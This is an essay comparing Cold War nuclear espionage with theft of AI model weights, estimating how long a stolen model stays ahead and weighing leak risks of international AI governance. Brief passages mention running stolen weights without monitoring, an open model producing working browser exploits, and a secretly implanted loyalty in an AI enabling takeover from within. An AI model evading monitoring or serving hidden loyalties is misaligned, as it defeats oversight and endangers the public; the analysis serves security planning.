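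Two years seems about right for the design alone. The Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that if they had got it sooner, their first bomb would have been the simpler *gun* type, which fires one piece of uranium into another. So even without working out implosion, they could probably have had a gun-type bomb soon after 1951. But spies helped with enrichment too, so a program with no stolen information might have taken longer.

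### What the stolen information was good for

The leak mainly helped the Soviets avoid dead ends. The Americans had first planned to use the gun design for plutonium as well, but they found that plutonium atoms split spontaneously too often for it to work, and had to develop implosion in a hurry. Holloway says this was completely new to the Soviets, who had no plutonium to test when the information reached them from Los Alamos.

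Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not tell most of his colleagues where such information came from. He proposed promising lines of research and made suggestions in seminars, and the physicists then did the work themselves, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's account of Holloway's book (1995). Many of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and Kurchatov became known for his scientific intuition.

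The Soviets therefore used the stolen data more to check their own results than to replace them. Doing the work themselves was slower than copying, but sensible when the source might be mistaken or planted. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, trusted neither his spies nor his scientists. After the Soviet test in 1949, he asked a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 whether the two explosions had looked the same.

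The hydrogen bomb provides a small natural experiment. In 1948 the Soviets received information about an early American design. They gave it to one team, under Yakov Zeldovich, and withheld it from another, which included Andrei Sakharov. They tested Sakharov's design first, in August 1953. By then the Americans had switched to a different design from the one in the stolen papers. Holloway thinks the Soviets then found the modern two-stage design themselves. They tested it in November 1955, three years after the Americans first had. Their first atomic bomb, built from a stolen design, had come four years after the American one. By the 1950s they had the mines, reactors and laboratories they had lacked in 1945, which probably explains much of the difference.

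### Uranium and priorities

A leak can also go unused. The British report concluding that a bomb was possible reached Moscow in October 1941, as the German army approached the city. Beria suspected a trap, and Kurchatov did not see the report until about a year later. As late as May 1945, he and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people for his laboratory. Only the bombing of Hiroshima, which was public knowledge, led Stalin to order a crash program.

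The Soviets still had to find uranium. In 1945 they found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. If he was right, the find saved half as much time as all the spying. In 1946 they found the large East German deposits that supplied the early program. The program missed the 1947 date Kurchatov had originally promised for a bomb, and problems with plutonium production later forced the Soviets to close their first production reactor for a year.

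### What the Americans published

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released an account of how it had built the bomb, written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. A commercial edition of 60,000 copies came out that September and sold out the same day, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*. The Soviets translated it, and Time's *Espionage Red Faces* reported that 30,000 copies were available to Russian readers.

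Smyth described the principle of the gun bomb and, in general terms, the processes that had produced the uranium and plutonium. He left out implosion. Groves had reasoned that outsiders would soon learn the general picture from newspapers, so he should protect the details. Critics at the time thought he should have protected the general picture instead, because anyone who knew which methods worked could work out the details.

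The Soviets read the report closely. The first edition mentioned that waste products in the fuel had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. Someone cut that sentence from the Princeton edition. The Russian translation was based mainly on the Princeton edition, but it includes the sentence. By comparing the two editions, the Soviets could see what the Americans regretted publishing.

We should therefore credit the spies with what they added to Smyth's report: the implosion design, details about plutonium, and several years' notice. Even the design may not have been so hard to find independently. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that in the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they did. But they worked two decades after Hiroshima,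 with far more published physics to draw on, and they didn't have to build it.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

Building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge. For a study reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. They compare the task to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but nobody learns from a book.

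MacKenzie and Spinardi start with Los Alamos, where in April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave new arrivals five lectures that already contained the basic idea of the bomb. The laboratory needed more than two years to turn that idea into a weapon. Designers interviewed for the study said they still relied on judgment, which they tested against real explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that the Soviets and the British, who both set out to reproduce an American bomb, largely had to reinvent it. They also argue that if everyone with the skill died without training successors, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons and would have to develop them again.

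Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that American laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 fully capable designers at the height of the Cold War. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet their first two tests failed, and one did not knock down the tower that held the device.

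That example is weaker than it looks, because Livermore was deliberately trying new kinds of weapon. Britain is a bigger problem for the theory. It had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, while the Soviets had only the papers. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, Britain should have finished first, but it tested its first bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. The Soviets put far more people and money into their program. Dennis concludes, probably rightly, that a program without the necessary skill fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but can still succeed.

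### Libya

Libya is the usual example of a country that bought the technology without the skill. Dennis says Khan apparently promised it a *turnkey* system, one that the customer only has to switch on. Libya got centrifuge parts and a bomb design from him but never had a working enrichment plant.

Pakistan succeeded with related machines. It could draw on Khan's experience in the Netherlands, and its own engineers could learn from the failures. Libya seems to have had few people who could do the same.

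Lack of time may also help explain why Libya never had a plant running. It gave up its program only a year after the main deliveries of advanced parts began, and even a country with excellent engineers might not have had a plant running by then. But Libya had bought older machines first and did not get a plant running with those either, so lack of time was probably not the only reason.

### Why model weights are different

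Stolen model weights transfer more of a developer's capability than a stolen bomb design does, because the weights already contain the results of the developer's skilled work. The thief needs suitable computers and some fairly standard software to use them. To use a bomb design, a thief would have to build an industry and learn skills such as machining plutonium. Hobbyists were running LLaMA at home within days of its leak. The largest current models need expensive clusters of chips, but a government or a large company could provide them.

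Someone who steals a model's weights gets a product but not the ability to make the next one. The weights don't show how the developer chose the data, which experiments failed, or how the engineers kept a huge training run from going wrong. By 1949 the Soviets had reactors and people who could improve on the American bomb design, but a company that only ran a stolen model would be no better at training its own.

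A thief could still train its own models to imitate the stolen one, a method called distillation, which works better with the weights than through an interface. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a guess that distillation can reduce several-fold the computing power needed to reach a given ability. The theft could therefore keep helping the thief after the stolen model was out of date.

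Leaked training methods are more like the stolen bomb data. The recipient learns which methods succeed and avoids dead ends, but still has to do the work. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months with little public information. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several competitors had their own within months. As with Hiroshima, knowing that something was possible probably helped.

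Computing power then becomes the constraint, as uranium was for the Soviets. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need experiments to make it work on its own systems and a new training run, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so learning from others evidently doesn't spare them the research. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the two combined.

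### How long would a stolen model stay ahead?

A stolen model gives its holder no advantage once anyone can download an equally good one. We can therefore estimate how long the advantage lasts from how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it measured how far back it had to go to find a time when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

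Other tests give longer lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on hacking tasks and simulated attacks on company networks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests and private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The table also includes newer figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

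| Source | Abilities tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | 3.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4 to 6 |
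| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8 to 10 |

The private tests are probably the better guide to real ability, since developers of open models seem to tune their models more heavily to the public ones. It's less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's latest figure for the lag on hacking is shorter than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but the general lag measured by Epoch AI grew slightly over a similar period.

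All these figures measure past progress, but a stolen model's shelf life depends on future progress. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leaders had the followers' current capability, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the followers will need to reach the leaders' current capability. The two gaps are equal only if both sides advance steadily, and the leaders' capability jumped in April 2026. AISI warns that its result does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 at hacking.

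Epoch AI's data suggest that the forward-looking gap may be the longer one. The average gap in its scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. If open developers improve at the pace OpenAI did, a model stolen on its release day would stay ahead of open models for about eight months rather than four.

Forecasts can also overestimate how far behind a rival is. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivaled the best American ones on key tests. But those tests were general, and the October figure for hacking is still at the short end of Amodei's range.

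My best estimate from these numbers is that a stolen model has a shelf life of roughly four to ten months. Several things could move a particular theft outside that range. A thief who takes a model before its release also gains the months that the developer would have kept it private. A rival with good closed models of its own gains less than a hobbyist does. The shelf life would lengthen if the leading open developers stopped publishing their weights, as Alibaba has shown signs of doing.

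AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. But anyone can already download a dangerous model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A leak of a better model therefore adds only the attacks that GLM-5.3 can't produce.

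### Probability and advantage

Suppose a downloadable model will match a new model eight months after its release. A leak of the new model's weights on the first day would give the recipient eight months of advantage, and a leak in the seventh month would give hardly any.

The first column shows the chance of a leak before the model loses its lead, and the second shows the average advantage if a leak happens. Their product is the expected advantage, the best single measure of what the developer risks giving away.

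| Who can copy the weights | Chance of a leak | Months gained if it leaks | Expected months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 7.7% | 4.1 | 0.31 |
| 200 people | 14.8% | 4.1 | 0.61 |
| 100 people, then 200 after four months | 11.3% | 3.4 | 0.39 |
| 100 people, but the model stays ahead for 16 months | 14.8% | 8.2 | 1.21 |

Doubling the number of people with access roughly doubles the expected advantage. If the developer waits four months before admitting the second hundred people, that group adds only about a quarter as much risk, because its members have less time to leak the model and it is worth less if they do.

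Doubling the shelf life has a larger effect than doubling the number of people. It nearly quadruples the expected advantage, because a leak has twice as long to happen and transfers twice as much on average. When leaks are rare, the expected advantage is close to *rS*²/2, where *r* is the monthly chance of a leak and *S* is the shelf life in months.

Centrifuge designs stayed useful for decades. Libya was still ordering machines based on a URENCO design in 2000, about 25 years after Khan left the Netherlands. By the same formula, if a secret stays useful for 25 years rather than eight months, the monthly leak rate would have to be about 1,400 times lower to keep the expected advantage the same.

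## Do these episodes count against giving more countries a say over advanced AI?

A few companies, most of them American, decide how to build and release the most capable AI models. Several proposals would give other countries a share in those decisions through a treaty, a joint project or a network of government safety institutes. The obvious objection is that sharing decisions means sharing secrets:

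1. A country needs sensitive information to decide well.
2. Each country that joins the decisions therefore adds people who hold that information.
3. More holders mean more leaks.
4. A leak of advanced AI could do grave harm that nobody can reverse.

### Who makes the argument

Most of these points come from people who favor international cooperation. Thurnherr, who states the third step, wants safety institutes to share a lot with each other. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which proposes a single world facility for advanced AI, concedes that including more countries "may pose a direct tradeoff with security". Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favors a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. But it lists "more actors"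 as a disadvantage compared with a US-only government project, because they could make secrets harder to protect.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that participants in a joint safety project could copy a model's weights, imitate the model by collecting its answers, or learn enough about its design and training to rebuild it.

The research organization RAND (2024) makes a good case for the fourth step. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND notes that someone who stole such a model's weights could run it without any monitoring, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a stolen closed model could be riskier than an open-weight one, because it might lack the precautions that developers take before publishing weights.

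RAND advises AI companies to reduce how many people are authorized to access model weights and to set up programs against insider threats. This is sometimes a reason to keep other countries out, but only if their people would handle the weights. RAND also notes that most uses of a model don't require reading the full weights, so companies can protect the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. A country could vote on whether to release a model without any of its people having access to the weights.

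### What would each participant need to see?

| Participant | What it would need to see | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voting member | Little for a general rule; test results and known risks for a decision about one model | A company's plans, and clues for its rivals |
| Reader of safety evaluations | Results, and enough about the methods to judge them | Ways to draw out a model's dangerous abilities |
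| Inspector | The chips in a data center and what they are doing | Weaknesses that could help someone steal the weights |
| Partner laboratory | Use of the model, and for some research its weights and architecture | A permanent copy, or the methods for building the next model |

How much a voting member needs to know depends on what it is voting on. *MAGIC* proposes banning everyone outside its proposed facility from training models with more than a set amount of computing power. Governments could debate where to set that limit using mostly public information, but they would need to know much more to decide whether a particular new model was safe to release.

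Safety evaluations are sensitive even when they contain no part of the model. Thurnherr warns that leaked results could point competitors toward research they had not thought promising, and that an estimate of how much harm a model could do might encourage someone to try to obtain it. An institute that passes on too much could also lose the trust of the companies whose models it tests. If the law doesn't require those companies to cooperate, they may share less with the institute, and then even its own government will know less.

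An inspector checking a company's claim sometimes needs to learn less than a tester looking for new facts. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) distinguish between these two tasks in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Finding out what data a company used to train a model means searching through its secrets. If the company has already said which data it used, an inspector may only need to confirm or refute the claim.

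The Open Skies Treaty lets member countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another. The planes carry only certified sensors, which can't record more detail than the members have agreed to. The country being observed may inspect the plane first or supply its own. Limiting what an inspector sees on foot is harder. Someone who enters a data center to count chips may also notice its security systems. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on evaluations or infrastructure.

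Partner laboratories need the most access, but they don't all need the newest model's weights. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that researchers can develop safety tests through an interface. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, but perhaps those of an older model, which would do much less harm if they leaked.

Methods are harder to protect, since even a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. Researchers from two laboratories who work together every day will see and hear a good deal, even if the laboratories share no files.

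### Iraq's weapons declaration

The UN Security Council had ordered Iraq to account for its weapons programs, and on December 7, 2002, Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages. The Council's 15 members had to judge the document, which was partly about how to build a nuclear weapon.

The day before, all 15 members had agreed to wait for their copies while UN experts removed anything that could help someone make a bomb. This would have taken 7 to 10 days. The United States then decided not to wait, as Preston (2002) reported in *The New York Times*. It persuaded the other four permanent members (Britain, China, France and Russia) that the five should get the full text immediately. Colombia, which held the Council's presidency that month, went along. Colombia and the other nine elected members would get the edited version.

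The document was dangerous enough to justify some editing. Its table of contents listed sections on enriching uranium with centrifuges and lasers, and Iraq itself warned the Council against publishing the details. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) edited the nuclear part. According to its *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*, the agency removed information on weapons technology and on Iraq's attempts to develop it, along with anything that could serve as a "shopping list" of equipment or a guide to where to buy it.

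American officials argued that the five permanent members already had nuclear weapons and so had nothing to gain from the full text. This is a good argument about capability, since the text would not have helped France build its first bomb, but a leak from Paris would have been as bad as a leak from Dublin. The rule was also crude. US officials said they wanted to keep the details from countries that might be pursuing weapons, yet the rule excluded all ten elected members, which included Ireland, Norway and Singapore as well as Syria, as Inter Press Service reported. Excluding only the countries that seemed risky would have protected almost as much, but the Council would have had to name them.

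### What the editing cost

The elected members received about 3,500 pages on December 17, two days before the Council met, according to Dawn. The chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, addressed part of his briefing to members who had "only had the working version one day", according to the transcript in the Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19*. By then the United States had held the full text for more than a week. After the meeting, its ambassador accused Iraq of "material omissions" that amounted to a further breach of its obligations.

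An elected member could not easily check that accusation, because either Iraq or the editors could have left out whatever was missing from the edited copy. Even the IAEA had a similar problem. The nuclear part of the declaration did not mention Iraq's attempts to import aluminum tubes, which some suspected were for centrifuges, but the agency understood that the missile part did.

The editors may not have censored much. The IAEA called its own cuts minimal. Blix had said the main part of the declaration was about 3,000 pages long, so most of the missing 8,500 pages were probably supporting documents. But a country without the full text could not check this.

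Syria sent its copy back and asked for the full version. Its ambassador attended the meeting on December 19 but did not take part, saying that Syria could not evaluate the text or be party to conclusions about it, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002). Norway's foreign minister objected to the Council treating some members as "B-nations". Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, said after meeting Council members that they generally thought the decision was fine in substance, but that "the approach, style and the form was wrong", according to The Irish Times' *Annan unhappy with handling of Iraq dossier*.

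Annan's remark suggests that editing alone did not cause the resentment. All 15 members had accepted the editing when they expected to get the same text. The resentment began when five of them got better terms over a weekend, without another Council meeting.

The cuts also protected some people from embarrassment. The declaration named foreign companies that had supplied Iraq's weapons programs, and the permanent members had repeatedly opposed making such names public. A German newspaper obtained the names anyway and counted 80 German and 24 American firms, according to The Independent's *Leaked report says German and US firms supplied arms to Saddam*. Nobody has established who leaked them. Iraq may have done it, since it had written the document and wanted to embarrass Western governments. Editing the Council's copies could not have prevented a leak from Iraq.

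A list of suppliers can help a country build a bomb, as Khan's contacts helped Pakistan. It can also embarrass the governments that allowed the sales. Countries that receive only the edited text can't tell which of these reasons led to a cut, so they have to trust the countries that saw the full text.

### Does deciding well require secrets?

The Iraqi case counts against the first step of the objection. The Council needed to know whether Iraq still had banned weapons, and bomb-making instructions would not have helped it find out. Blix and the head of the IAEA both told the Council that the declaration contained little new about past weapons programs. The main uncertainty was whether Iraq was telling the truth, and inspections could tell members more about that than the missing pages could. Having the full text did not guarantee sound judgment either. The United States had it and invaded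 in March 2003, and its searches afterward found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

With AI, useful and dangerous information probably overlap more. A government voting on whether to release a model will want to know whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. Testers could summarize a failed safety test without revealing the questions. But a government that doubts the result will want to see the testers' methods, which could also help someone misuse the model.

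One remedy is a small expert body that sees everything and reports to all the members equally. Russia's ambassador made a similar argument about Iraq, saying that the Council as a whole should judge the declaration using the inspectors' reports. Such a body might give the full information to only a few dozen more people, however many countries vote. The members would then depend on the experts instead of on the best-informed government, which is an improvement only if they trust how the experts were chosen. A spy among the experts could also see more than a spy in any one delegation.

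### Votes without copies

Forethought's 2026 proposal separates voting from holding the model weights. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

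If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders a part. At least six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Suppose each founder has a 5 percent chance per year of losing whatever it holds, independently of the others. If all nine held full copies, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be 37 percent. If a thief needed six parts, the chance would be about one in a million.

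The real risk would be much higher than one in a million. A flaw in software that all the founders used could expose several parts at once. The project also has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a thief could try to steal them from a data center instead. But if the weights were divided, one careless founder couldn't lose the whole model alone.

Members of a joint AI project may eventually want more than votes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a US-led project with allies, expects that participating states and companies may want the trained weights. Running the model in several countries would also be more efficient and give users faster answers. The proposal therefore suggests that the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country if security is sufficient. *Computing Power and the Governance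 of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that such license holders would need extremely strong security. It suggests that the project might publish a model's weights once the risks seem low enough, perhaps after better models have overtaken it.

A project that at first gives its members only votes could thus end up with a copy of its AI in every member country. URENCO moved in the opposite direction, pooling designs at first and later supplying "black box" machines. Its customers were buying enriched uranium or the means to produce it, so most of them didn't need the designs. Governments that fear losing access to a vital technology in a crisis may be less willing to go without their own copy.

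### Would more members mean more leaks?

Most of the leakers in the historical cases, such as Fuchs and Khan, had technical access. The exception is John Cairncross, who leaked British atomic reports while working as a minister's private secretary. The episodes are therefore strong evidence against giving every member country a copy of the AI, but much weaker evidence against giving each one a vote. A vote still carries some risk, because officials who handle a decision maker's papers can leak them, as Cairncross did.

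The number of countries with access is a poor guide to the number of people with access. Suppose a company with 2,000 insiders lets eight more governments each send ten people to read its safety evaluations. Those 80 readers increase the number of insiders by 4 percent. Even if they leak at ten times the rate of the company's staff, the expected number of leaks rises by only 40 percent, and the readers can leak only the evaluations.

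Counting individual readers may understate the risk, however, because a government might decide to pass the results to its own AI companies. Choosing trustworthy readers would not prevent that. The other members would have to limit what that government received, or deter it with penalties for breaking the rules.

*MAGIC* answers the objection by proposing an institution with broad membership but narrow access to the most advanced research. The institution's scientists would work in compartments, and it would review research before sharing it, even with member countries. The paper cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that well-funded secrets can stay secret. This is a poor example, since the project hid its purpose from the public but not from the Soviet Union.

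The risk also depends on what a joint project would replace. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that some opportunities for theft grow with the number of projects, because each has its own security systems, while others grow with the total number of people and buildings. Merging several projects into one could therefore reduce the risk, unless the combined project became much bigger than all of them together. But a single project would be a more valuable target, so spies might try harder and start earlier. Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal but is unsure whether theft would be less likely overall.

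Giving countries a say might also make them less eager to steal. Forethought's 2026 proposal would offer countries outside the project cheap access to its models and a share of the equity if they stop training frontier models themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that rivals could gradually increase their investments in a joint project, since a country that has committed heavily is less likely to be hiding another project of the same size. These ideas are plausible but untested. A country could take the benefits and keep spying, especially if spying takes little effort and the other members seldom catch anyone.

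### Can partners guard against one another?

Partners can also make a project safer. Forethought's 2026 proposal would put half the data centers in the United States but give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for them. Its main purpose is to stop the United States from seizing the project, but dividing the model weights would also make theft harder for disloyal employees, who would need help from people in at least six countries.

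Outside experts could also notice things that one government's staff might miss or hide. Forethought warned in a 2024 note that someone in a single project could secretly make an AI loyal to a person or a small group, because few independent people would have the skill to detect it. Partner countries could supply some of those people, but they would need more access to examine the model closely enough. A project may therefore have to accept some risk of leaks to reduce the risk of a takeover from within.

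Each of these safeguards also creates a new vulnerability. A spy who gained control of one country's kill switch might be able to stop the whole project. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a country helping to build a verification tool could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find flaws.

Partners can't protect one another from breaches they don't know about, as Britain found when the Dutch kept quiet about Khan's theft. Countries that share responsibility for advanced AI would need the right to inspect one another's security and a deadline for reporting breaches.
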